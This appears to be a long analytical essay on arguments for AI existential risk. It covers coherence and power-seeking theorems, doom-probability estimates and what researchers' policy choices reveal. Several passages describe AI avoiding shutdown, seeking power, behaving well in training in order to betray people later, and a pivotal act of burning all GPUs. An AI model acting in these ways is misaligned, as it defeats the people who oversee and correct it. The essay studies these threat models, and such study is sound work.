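Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, denies that maximizing expected utility means having goals. Shah, an alignment researcher now at Google DeepMind, shows that any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. Take a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the robot's next action, and define

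U(h, a) = 1 if the robot's program would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The robot scores 1 at every step, and no other behaviour could score higher. It is therefore a perfect utility maximizer, and there is no obvious way to exploit it. But it has no reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown. A robot whose goal was to twitch as often as possible over the next century would, by contrast, have to protect its motors and its electricity supply.

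Shah's construction works because it assigns utility to whole histories instead of to states of the world. Assigning utility this way also means that an agent caught in a money pump need not be irrational. If the agent values having made the trades, then holding A after three swaps is a different outcome from holding A at the start, and the agent has paid for something it wanted. The four axioms allow such strange preferences.

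Shah does not conclude that AI will be safe. He agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent robot that only twitches, and he has since written that people will probably build goal-directed systems. But he argues that this prediction about what people will build does not follow from any theorem about rational choice.

Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts the reasoning as technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a connection of this kind, in which coherence arguments show a pressure toward goal-directed behavior without proving that a system will have goals. This is plausible for a system that already cares somewhat about outcomes, because it loses some of what it wants whenever its preferences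 conflict and so has a reason to remove the conflict. The twitching robot has no such reason because it doesn't care about outcomes.

Yudkowsky replies that Shah has missed how the argument works. Developers grade an AI on later results, so training penalizes a system for making trades that leave it where it started, and would weaken or remove any preference for such trades. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed AI, but in relying on it Yudkowsky gives up the claim that intelligence alone is enough to make a system goal-directed. The argument depends on what developers reward, and it does not obviously apply to a system that they train only to predict data.

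Companies that want AI to carry out projects lasting weeks will also favour systems that act consistently, because a system that keeps undoing its own work can't finish them. But a system could act consistently within each project and have no goals between projects. Yudkowsky's argument requires goals that last longer than a single project, because a machine that plans to rebel years from now must still have the same goal when the time comes.

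### Thornley's preferential gaps

Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid exploitation. People in AI safety had written for about fifteen years as if one did.

Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose a woman can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither to the other. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If the dollar doesn't change her mind, as it may well not, she has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, and no utility function can represent her preferences.

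Someone could try to exploit her by letting her either take the egg and a dollar now, or wait and then choose between the album and the egg alone. She doesn't prefer the egg and the dollar to the album, so she might wait. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg either, so she might then take the egg and end up a dollar worse off.

But her preferences don't force her to do this. She could follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After turning down the egg and the dollar, she would refuse the egg alone and take the album. Thornley proves that this rule protects her against every money pump for completeness and never makes her act against her preferences. The proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which choices are coming and that she can reason backwards from them.

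This problem also undermines the case for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for them assume completeness. The other theorems people cite don't provide the missing support. Dutch book arguments, for example, show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that are certain to lose, but they constrain only the agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

Ryan Doody writes in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that having incomplete preferences is enough to make an agent vulnerable to money pumps. Thornley could agree that such an agent might fall into one while denying that it must. Whether it must is the more useful question for predicting advanced AI, since a system capable of noticing the money pump could adopt the rule for avoiding it. Another critic offered a theorem of the kind Thornley says is missing. Thornley answered that its money pump rules out only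 cycles, which is less than transitivity requires. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C, has no cycle to exploit, even though no utility function fits its preferences.

Thornley is right that the coherence argument rests on doubtful assumptions as well as mathematics. But his objection is less reassuring than Shah's, because an AI that can't rank some options might still strictly prefer running the world to being switched off. Adam Bales suggests in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that working out what sort of goals, if any, an AI is likely to develop sometimes matters more than formally modelling its decisions.

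### How much power would an agent want?

Even an AI with definite goals might not seek power over humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential risk needs a much stronger form of instrumental convergence than its defenders have established. He finds two claims in Bostrom's definition. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve many different goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that many agents would probably pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

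A threat to humanity requires more than either claim. Thorstad calls the necessary version *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such things far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Agents can want something without pursuing it to that extreme. For example, most people want some money, but few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

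The usual informal defence is that developers will deploy misaligned agents and that misaligned agents would seek this much power. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous one would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or want something else so much that getting it would outweigh the harm. The failures researchers have seen don't show misalignment this severe. In one experiment, an agent that learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests, but it was a very simple system.

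Thorstad also tested an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused for sensible moral reasons.

This is Thorstad's weakest evidence. Bostrom already expected a superintelligence to understand what its programmers meant, and doubted only that it would care. A model's answer in a chat is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent, and the models in the rogue incidents of 2026 could presumably have explained why their behaviour was wrong. But Thorstad is right that these doubts are not an argument that AI goals will be bad enough to cause catastrophe.

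The formal defence comes from theorems, mainly one that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They measure the power of a position by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have. Positions that leave more options open tend to give more power, and shutdown leaves only one. In a simplified version, an agent chooses to spend the rest of its time in one of three rooms or in a shutdown state. If these four options have different rewards, assigned at random, shutdown has the highest a quarter of the time, so three agents in four avoid it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

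Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as wanting to rule, since an AI devoted to saving whales would also want to be well placed to save them. He then replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and three others remain outside it, the same counting method predicts that 97 per cent of agents will go to Dreamland and stay there. Defenders can accept this prediction, which would give them an easy way to make AI safe, or say that a clever agent would see through the trick, which means giving up counting options as a guide to behaviour.

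His deepest objection is that shuffling rewards does not show what a trained system would do. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but a decent person who helps her did not come close to becoming a robber, because that person's values weren't drawn at random.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more modest version of the idea. He too imagines an agent with randomly generated goals and concludes that power is useful for most of them. But an observer who doesn't know the goals often can't tell which of two options gives more power. For example, if an agent wants to reach one room in a building and the observer doesn't know which, the observer can't predict whether it will choose a key to rooms 1 and 2 or a key to rooms 3 and 4. The observer can be much more confident that it will choose a key to 99 rooms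 over a key to the one that remains, and a master key is never worse than any other. Tarsney therefore finds instrumental convergence more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

His result does not answer Thorstad's point about training, since developers don't give AI random goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by deriving an incentive to seek power without averaging over possible goals. But it concedes that knowing an incentive's direction without its size "yields an incentive, not a prediction".

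### What each case would lose

MIRI's case depends the most on this claim. One of the five main points in *The Problem* is that superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, and the story of Bob the dictator works only if Bob wants something for long enough to wait for it. If capable AI had no lasting goals, engineers might still build dangerous machines, but the machines would not be working against them. MIRI would then lose most of its reason to expect that an AI that behaved well before the first critical try would stop behaving well after it.

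Yudkowsky's case is weakened much less if only the theorems fail. Bales notes that Yudkowsky's views are more nuanced than the simple argument from expected utility, and Yudkowsky's reply to Shah relies on training. But some of his other predictions seem to need a more idealised kind of rationality. One is that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another and exclude humanity.

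Christiano mostly criticizes Yudkowsky's confidence. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he calls Yudkowsky's reasoning about convergent incentives and consequentialism "too sloppy to get to correct conclusions" and the resulting claims "wildly overconfident". But he agrees that AI could seek power, and his own main worry is that it could deliberately disempower humanity. If he is right about the reasoning, MIRI's worry is still serious, but its near-certainty is not justified.

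Bostrom hardly needs the coherence argument, because he starts with an agent that has a final goal. He does need instrumental convergence. Without it, a superintelligence with an odd but modest goal, such as making a million paperclips, would have no reason to take over the world. Thorstad's distinction between what would be useful to agents and what they will probably pursue applies directly to Bostrom, whose definition of convergence moves from the first to the second. Tarsney's result helps Bostrom more than most, because his first superintelligence has the near-absolute power that makes convergence most predictive. If the convergence claim were false, Bostrom would lose his 2014 account of how superintelligence could cause extinction, but he could keep his broader claim that it may decide humanity's future.

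Carlsmith avoids the coherence argument by defining his APS systems as planners. Whether capable AI will be like this then depends on what people can build and want to build, which his first two premises cover. This was still uncertain when Rose Hadshar interviewed six researchers working on the danger for *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023). Most of them called the evidence for misaligned power-seeking at least somewhat speculative, and one thought existing systems were not goal-directed enough to show it. By 2025 Carlsmith thought AI agents already met many of his conditions.

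Thorstad's critique affects Carlsmith's third and fourth premises, on the difficulty of alignment and on harmful power-seeking. If it persuaded someone to halve both probabilities, Carlsmith's original total would fall from about 5 per cent to

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.325 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.013,

or 1.3 per cent. Carlsmith has since dealt with part of the objection himself. His employee who could rob her company is in much the same position as Thorstad outside the bank. Carlsmith's conditions for going rogue explain when an agent would seek power, but they still leave open how often developers will produce one that meets them.

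In Christiano's account, training can find influence-seeking policies and competition can spread them, so he does not need to prove that intelligence brings goals. He agrees with Yudkowsky that training an AI on a reward does not generally make it want that reward. But he also expects sufficiently capable AIs with very different motives to behave well in training to keep their influence. This is a claim of instrumental convergence, so he still relies on that idea even though he criticizes Yudkowsky's reasoning. If the claim were false, influence-seekers could still arise by chance and spread, but Christiano would have less reason to expect them to be common.

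Bengio would gain if the coherence argument failed, because his remedy, Scientist AI, is an intelligent system without goals. It would be impossible if every sufficiently intelligent system had to pursue goals. Shah imagines a similar system, which can predict the world accurately but does not act on its predictions. Bengio's account of the danger does rely on instrumental convergence, but part of it could hold without that, because a model that had copied people's fear of death would resist shutdown whether or not this served some further goal.

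The structural accounts use none of these arguments. They hold that institutions can stop serving people even if every AI is obedient. They do assume that AI can run a company or a ministry for years, which takes some consistency, but an AI can get that consistency from its instructions, without any goal of its own. So even if Thorstad is right about every agent he discusses, citizens could still lose their influence to AI systems that never sought it.

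| Case | Why its AI pursues goals | Loss if intelligence alone does not imply goals | Loss if agents with goals rarely seek power over humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Training for results, and a general view of how intelligence works | Some of its certainty | Nearly everything |
| Bostrom | He assumes an agent with a final goal | Little | The 2014 route to extinction |
| Carlsmith | He defines APS systems as planners | None | Most of the case |
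| Christiano | Training selects policies that score well | None | Much of the case for a permanent loss of control |
| Bengio | Imitation of people and reinforcement learning | None, and his remedy needs this to be true | Most of the case for loss of control, but not for misuse |
| Structural accounts | Owners give it tasks | None | None |

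## Why catastrophe probabilities differ so widely among people who share the worry

In April 2023 Christiano published several probabilities for AI going badly wrong. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* lists them. He gave a 22 per cent chance that AI systems take over, made up of 15 per cent for systems that humans build and 7 per cent for smarter systems that those systems build later. He gave a 20 per cent chance that most humans die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 points of that, and other causes, such as more destructive wars, for the remaining 9. Finally, he gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within those ten years:

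22 (takeover) + 9 (mass death without takeover) + 15 (other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia) = 46.

A journalist could correctly have reported Christiano's *p(doom)*, the field's nickname for the probability of disaster, as 20, 22 or 46 per cent, depending on which outcome counted as disaster. Christiano also warned that he might say 33 per cent one day and 66 the next without having learned anything new.

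People who take AI existential risk seriously put the probability of catastrophe anywhere from a few per cent to near-certainty. They may be predicting different events, or giving different probabilities to the same premises. They may also start from different views of how the world usually works, or hold theories with different core commitments.

### Different events

If people disagree mainly because they are answering different questions, their estimates should converge when they all answer the same one. Published estimates seldom allow that comparison. The table includes figures from Geoffrey Irving (who has worked on AI safety for the British government), Buck Shlegeris (who runs the research group Redwood Research), Dario Amodei (Anthropic's chief executive) and Evan Hubinger (a safety researcher at Anthropic). The New York Times (2025), in *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All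 Down*, reports that Yudkowsky gave his estimate to a reporter at their first meeting.

| Who | When | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Reported September 2025 | 99.5% | AI kills the reporter |
| Soares | 2021 | Over 77% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 |
| Irving | October 2026 | 50% | Doom, if someone builds superintelligence |
| Shlegeris | 2026 | About 35% | AI takeover within ten years |
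| Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Bengio | July 2023 | About 20% | Catastrophe, including people turning AI against humanity |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |

Bengio has since stopped giving a figure, and Christiano's latest statement has none either. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

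Shlegeris estimated the probability of takeover and Hubinger the probability of extinction, which helps explain why Shlegeris's figure of 35 per cent is more than three times Hubinger's. Shlegeris mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying 35 per cent by a quarter gives about 9 per cent, close to Hubinger's figure, although Greenblatt allows three centuries for the extinction to happen.

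Lists of estimates usually omit the definitions and time frames behind them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts Christiano at 46 per cent and Bengio at 20, while warning that forecasters define doom differently and often leave out the time frame. If it had listed Christiano's takeover figure instead, the two men would seem to agree, but the comparison would still be misleading because Bengio's figure includes human misuse. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, then restates it as "by 2030", which removes more than half of the decade.

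An estimate also depends on what the forecaster expects people to do about the danger. Christiano put the chance of takeover by systems that humans build at 15 per cent, assuming realistic efforts to prevent it, and at about 50 per cent without any such effort. Someone who shared his view of the technology but expected governments and companies to do nothing would therefore give the higher figure.

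Even people who answer the same question disagree widely. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in the field asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 per cent and the range was 5 to 95 per cent. Their comments suggest that some of this spread came from different interpretations of "disempowerment". One respondent, for example, did not count a future in which people deliberately hand over to a successor species that shares many of their values.

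Estimates can depend more on who is asked than on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A minority who gave very high answers pulled up the mean. When the question covered only the next hundred years, the mean was 14.4 per cent and the median was again 5 per cent, so adding a deadline made little difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 per cent on a similar question among people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard.

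The best evidence that events matter comes from a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024). The project brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. At the end, the median worried participant gave a 20 per cent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, more than 160 times the median sceptic's 0.12 per cent.

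The project defined a catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year for a million years. An AI takeover that left two million people alive in a rich economy run by machines would not have counted. When participants considered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including the loss of half the population or very low human well-being, the median was 40 per cent among worried participants and 30 per cent among sceptics. This question changed both the deadline and the outcomes, so it doesn't show which mattered more. The deadline probably mattered a good deal, because the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

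### Different probabilities for the same premises

Carlsmith's reviewers offer a better test because most of them gave probabilities for the same six premises about the same event. If they disagreed about only one or two premises, evidence about those could narrow the gap between their overall probabilities. The table gives their estimates, made from 2021 onwards, but omits two anonymous reviewers, whose overall probabilities were 2 per cent and under 0.001 per cent.

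| Reviewer | Possible by 2070 | Incentives | Alignment hard | Harmful failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | – | – | – | – | Over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
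| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Soares used his own version of the later premises, assigning a 95 per cent probability to alignment being hard and the same to catastrophe if people deployed misaligned systems.

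Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to about 44 per cent, roughly 8.5 times Carlsmith's 5.1. Dividing each of Kokotajlo's probabilities by Carlsmith's shows where the difference comes from:

1.18 × 1.13 × 1.88 × 1.38 × 2.38 × 1.03 ≈ 8.5.

Because these ratios multiply, each premise's share of the gap is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of 8.5. Disempowerment accounts for about 40 per cent, the difficulty of alignment 29, harmful failures 15 and timelines 8, and the other two premises make up the rest. Both men thought AI might well do a trillion dollars of damage, and they disagreed most about whether people would recover from it. Kokotajlo thought much of the optimism about recovery relied on smaller accidents coming first as a warning, and he saw many ways suitable warnings might never come.

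Kokotajlo gave a total of 65 per cent, not the 44 per cent calculated from his probabilities for the premises. The reviewers did not have to calculate their totals that way, and he was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. His probabilities for the premises therefore leave out part of his view.

Estimates of when people could build the dangerous systems mattered much less than estimates for other premises. Thorstad gave the lowest total, even though he gave these systems a higher chance of being possible by 2070 than Carlsmith did. Carlsmith's total was more than 200,000 times as high, mainly because Thorstad put the alignment premise at one in a thousand and disempowerment at one in two hundred.

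If all the reviewers accepted that such systems are possible and kept their other answers the same, Kokotajlo's product would rise from 44 to 57 per cent, Carlsmith's from 5 to 8 and Garfinkel's from 0.4 to 1.4. Most of the spread would remain, but the philosopher David Wallace would go from 2 per cent to 17 and overtake Carlsmith. Wallace's original figure was low mostly because he expected AI to take longer.

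A group of superforecasters also answered Carlsmith's questions. In May 2023 their combined forecasts for the six premises were 80, 90, 58, 25, 5 and 40 per cent. They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which multiply to 42 per cent on their figures and 21 per cent on his, but far less worried about the last three, which multiply to 0.5 per cent on theirs and about 25 per cent on his. Their overall forecast was 1 per cent, although their six figures multiply to only 0.2 per cent.

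Part of that difference is ethical. The superforecasters thought it only 40 per cent likely that permanently disempowering nearly everyone would be an existential catastrophe, while Carlsmith thought it 95 per cent likely. He wrote that this premise was largely a matter of philosophy, so he had less reason to defer to skilled forecasters. He also didn't find their arguments very persuasive, though he became somewhat less sure of his own estimates after seeing theirs.

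People outside this group also disagree about recovery. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, who rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers and other academics gave fairly similar ratings to the claim that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, averaging 3.71 and 3.35 respectively. They differed much more on whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, where safety researchers averaged 1.29 and other academics 2.93. Only about a tenth of the people Field invited took part, and few of those were safety researchers, so the exact averages deserve little weight.

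Forecasters can also show how much one premise matters by changing it and answering the same question again. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* survey asked experts how likely an AI-related catastrophe was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave a 2 per cent chance of this by 2100 if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and 10 per cent if it progressed rapidly. This fivefold difference is far smaller than the differences among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report.

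### Different background views

A general outlook could affect many premises. Someone who thinks that societies usually correct their mistakes will expect developers to fix alignment, regulators to catch what developers miss, and armies to cope with the rest. If background views cause the disagreement, people should lean the same way on most premises, and long discussion of the evidence should change their estimates little. Kokotajlo fits this pattern well, since he was more pessimistic than Carlsmith on all six premises, but the superforecasters fit it less well because they leaned one way on three premises and the other way on the rest.

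The Forecasting Research Institute's project tested the second prediction directly. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Yet the sceptics' median estimate rose only from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and some of those who lowered their estimates credited growing public attention to AI risk rather than the sceptics' arguments.

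Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Much of the disagreement has been traced to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out.

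Carlsmith and one of his reviewers, Leopold Aschenbrenner, disagreed over a similar pair of comparisons. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), Aschenbrenner argued that competition already keeps powerful, badly aligned agents such as China and Amazon in check, and that rival AI systems would restrain one another in the same way. Carlsmith replied that humans also compete with one another, yet chimpanzees have lost control of their future. The two gave identical probabilities for incentives, the difficulty of alignment and harmful failures, but Aschenbrenner's total was a tenth of Carlsmith's because he expected slower progress, easier correction and a less terrible outcome if correction failed.

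Carlsmith has the stronger argument in this exchange, because rivalry among AI systems helps people only if people control some of the stronger ones. But his reply shows only that competition would not be enough by itself. It doesn't establish how often people would keep that control, and estimates of that depend heavily on which comparison is used.

Christiano explained his optimism in much the same terms in 2019, when he thought that failure to align AI would make the future about 10 per cent worse on average. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he starts by assuming that very few problems are bad enough to destroy a tenth of the future's value. He then counts the ways the harm might be avoided, which he calls "saving throws". There may be no serious alignment problem. If there is one, researchers may solve it in advance, developers may cope by trial and error, or people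 may decide not to build the dangerous system.

He put the chance of a real problem at about two in three. If each of the other three protections failed half the time, and they failed independently, the chance of disaster would be

2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 ≈ 8 per cent.

The halves are invented, and Christiano himself pointed out that incompetent people are likely to fail at several of these things together. If one failure meant that all three failed, the chance would be 33 per cent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether people who make one serious mistake will also make the others.

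Christiano thought that MIRI's researchers were more pessimistic than he was partly because they believed people already had enough evidence that alignment was hard and had ignored it. He was not yet convinced himself, so he did not find the failure to convince everyone else ominous. He expected clearer evidence if the problem proved hard, and thought people would respond to it. He said that even if he learned that AI built with existing methods would definitely kill everyone, he would still be less pessimistic than MIRI, because people might choose not to build it.

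Estimates also differ because people give different weight to other people's judgment. In 2024 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton put the danger at over 50 per cent based on his own view of the arguments, but at 10 to 20 per cent after allowing for the opinions of others. Someone who accepted all of Hinton's reasoning but gave less weight to his colleagues' opinions would give a much higher estimate.

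Moral values seem to matter less than beliefs about facts, causes and the future. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into chains of premises. They paired each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, and found that 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs contradicted each other. In these pairs they looked for *root divergences*, disagreements that would remain even if the speakers settled all their others. On average, 40.1 per cent of the root divergences concerned cause and effect, 25.7 per cent forecasts, 19.0 per cent present facts and 11.1 per cent what is desirable.

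This agrees with the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that the two sides expect different things to happen. But the method picks up only premises that speakers state or clearly imply, so it would largely miss a general feeling that the world is robust or fragile. It also compares optimists with pessimists, and two pessimists may disagree about different things.

### Different cores

If a theory's core determined its holder's estimate of catastrophe, people who shared a core would give similar numbers and people with different cores would not. MIRI fits the first half of this prediction, since Yudkowsky and Soares are both very pessimistic. Their core also helps explain their pessimism. If alignment achieved in weak systems does not last in strong ones, and nobody gets a second try, most of the chances Christiano sees to avert catastrophe disappear.

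In other cases, people's theories predict their estimates less well. Critch, who sees competition as the cause and doesn't think catastrophe requires a power-seeking AI, gave 85 per cent in November 2024. David Duvenaud, who helped write Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment, gave the same figure in April 2025. Both estimates are closer to Soares's than to Christiano's, although the two men's theories have less in common with MIRI's. Carlsmith's reviewers all estimated the probability of the same causal route, from planning through power-seeking to disempowerment, yet their totals ranged from almost zero to over 77 per cent.

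Expectations about the speed of progress do not separate the camps well either. At the 2026 summit, attendees who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in estimates.

A person's core commitment probably has more influence on which evidence would change their estimate than on the estimate itself. In 2019 Christiano said he would learn a lot from seeing whether AI systems, despite modest efforts to prevent it, behave well in order to betray people later. He expects developers to meet weak forms of the problem first, so such observations can change his estimate a lot in either direction. Good news from weak systems changes Yudkowsky's and Soares's estimates much less, as Barak complained.

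A single probability does not show how strong the evidence behind it is. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) mocks such figures as made up, and Christiano would partly agree, since he called his own figures best guesses and said he had no calibrated model behind them. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a risk. The underlying method gives two numbers: *belief*, the support for the claim, and *plausibility*, which is 1 minus the support for its opposite.

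Suppose two people both put the probability of catastrophe at 50 per cent. One has strong evidence on each side, with a belief of 0.45 and a plausibility of 0.55. The other has almost no evidence, with a belief of 0.1 and a plausibility of 0.9, and should expect to revise that estimate much more as evidence comes in. In 2023 Christiano was closer to the second, writing that he had "very little idea about how real a problem takeover will be" and had little sympathy for anyone confident either way.

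## What research and policy choices show about each camp's commitments

Christiano had already worked for years on preventing AI takeover when he wrote in 2023 that he had very little idea how real a problem it would be. People often act on a premise before they can estimate its probability, so their research and their demands on governments may show which premises they hold fixed even when their estimates do not.

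Such evidence varies in strength. Let A be something a person did and C a claim the person may be committed to. The act is good evidence of the commitment only if the ratio

P(A if the person is committed to C) / P(A if not)

is well above 1. An employee who signs a letter after the chief executive has signed it might have done so either way, so the ratio is close to 1. An organisation that gives up the research it was known for pays a price, and fewer motives would explain its choice.

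### MIRI changes its remedy

MIRI gave up its best-known research, *agent foundations*, after specialising in it for years. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions, even when it is part of the world it reasons about. If experiments on weak AI are a poor guide to strong AI, researchers need a theory that predicts how a strong system will behave before anyone runs it.

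By 2022 Yudkowsky did not expect such a theory in time, and any hope in *AGI Ruin* depends on a pivotal act. He argues that chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. Building a weak, safe system wouldn't stop them, so someone must use an aligned AI for one drastic act that would, while few others have such a system. He thinks this act would require an AI powerful enough to be dangerous, because if a weaker one could do it, people could already do it without AI.

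This remedy was poorly suited to the problem Yudkowsky described. An AI able to burn all GPUs could also kill everyone, so its makers would have to succeed on the first critical try, and Yudkowsky expected them to fail.

MIRI turned towards policy and communications in mid-2023, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from its governance team. In its summary of the agenda, MIRI explains that the team favours building an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI worldwide. An internationally coordinated halt would follow.

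*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead it, and it would have to cover every country. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, a common AI chip, or their equivalent would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025. If each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they would take about two years to reach the banned level, so hiding a cluster that small would achieve little. Better algorithms can make up for fewer chips, so the treaty would also ban some research.

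MIRI has dropped the pivotal act but kept the claim about the first critical try. Scher and colleagues expect far harder alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. This suggests that the pivotal act was part of MIRI's protective belt, while the claim about the first try is much closer to its core.

MIRI also still holds that partial restraint would fail, so asking only the most careful company to wait would not be enough. *AGI Ruin* argues that if one developer holds back, another will destroy the world about six months later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a deal between the two countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. The earlier remedy was to destroy everyone's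 chips and the newer one is to find them and monitor their use, but both are meant to stop all the other developers.

The idea of a halt predates 2025. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that people can't just decide not to build AI, but he made one exception, for halting progress in both hardware and software across the whole Earth. MIRI now proposes something close to that, although its treaty would let factories keep making chips under supervision. Its judgement of what governments might accept seems to have changed. That supports placing the remedy in the protective belt, but it makes the test less severe, because MIRI adopted an option that its theory had always left open.

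A group can also change its plan because its core commitment has changed. A reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter pointed out that MIRI's founders originally set out to bring about superintelligence, with no concern for making it friendly. They dropped that aim after Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence would not be benevolent by default. Between 2022 and 2025, by contrast, the plan changed but the main premise did not.

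MIRI's staff now do the research that a halt would need. Its governance team's website lists a 2026 study of how inspectors could catch developers who secretly spread a training run over many sites during a pause. This work suggests that they doubt companies can align each model as they go along.

### What the other camps build and ask for

| Camp | Research | Policy | Premise that makes both sensible |
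|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Verifying limits on chips and training | A global halt | Alignment achieved in weak systems may not last in strong ones, and rivals overtake anyone who stops alone |
| Christiano | Supervising and testing AI | Outside testing, and now an immediate slowdown | Weak systems show the problem early enough for people to learn from them, given time |
| Bostrom | Models of when to launch | A short pause late in development | Safety research goes fastest with the real system at hand |
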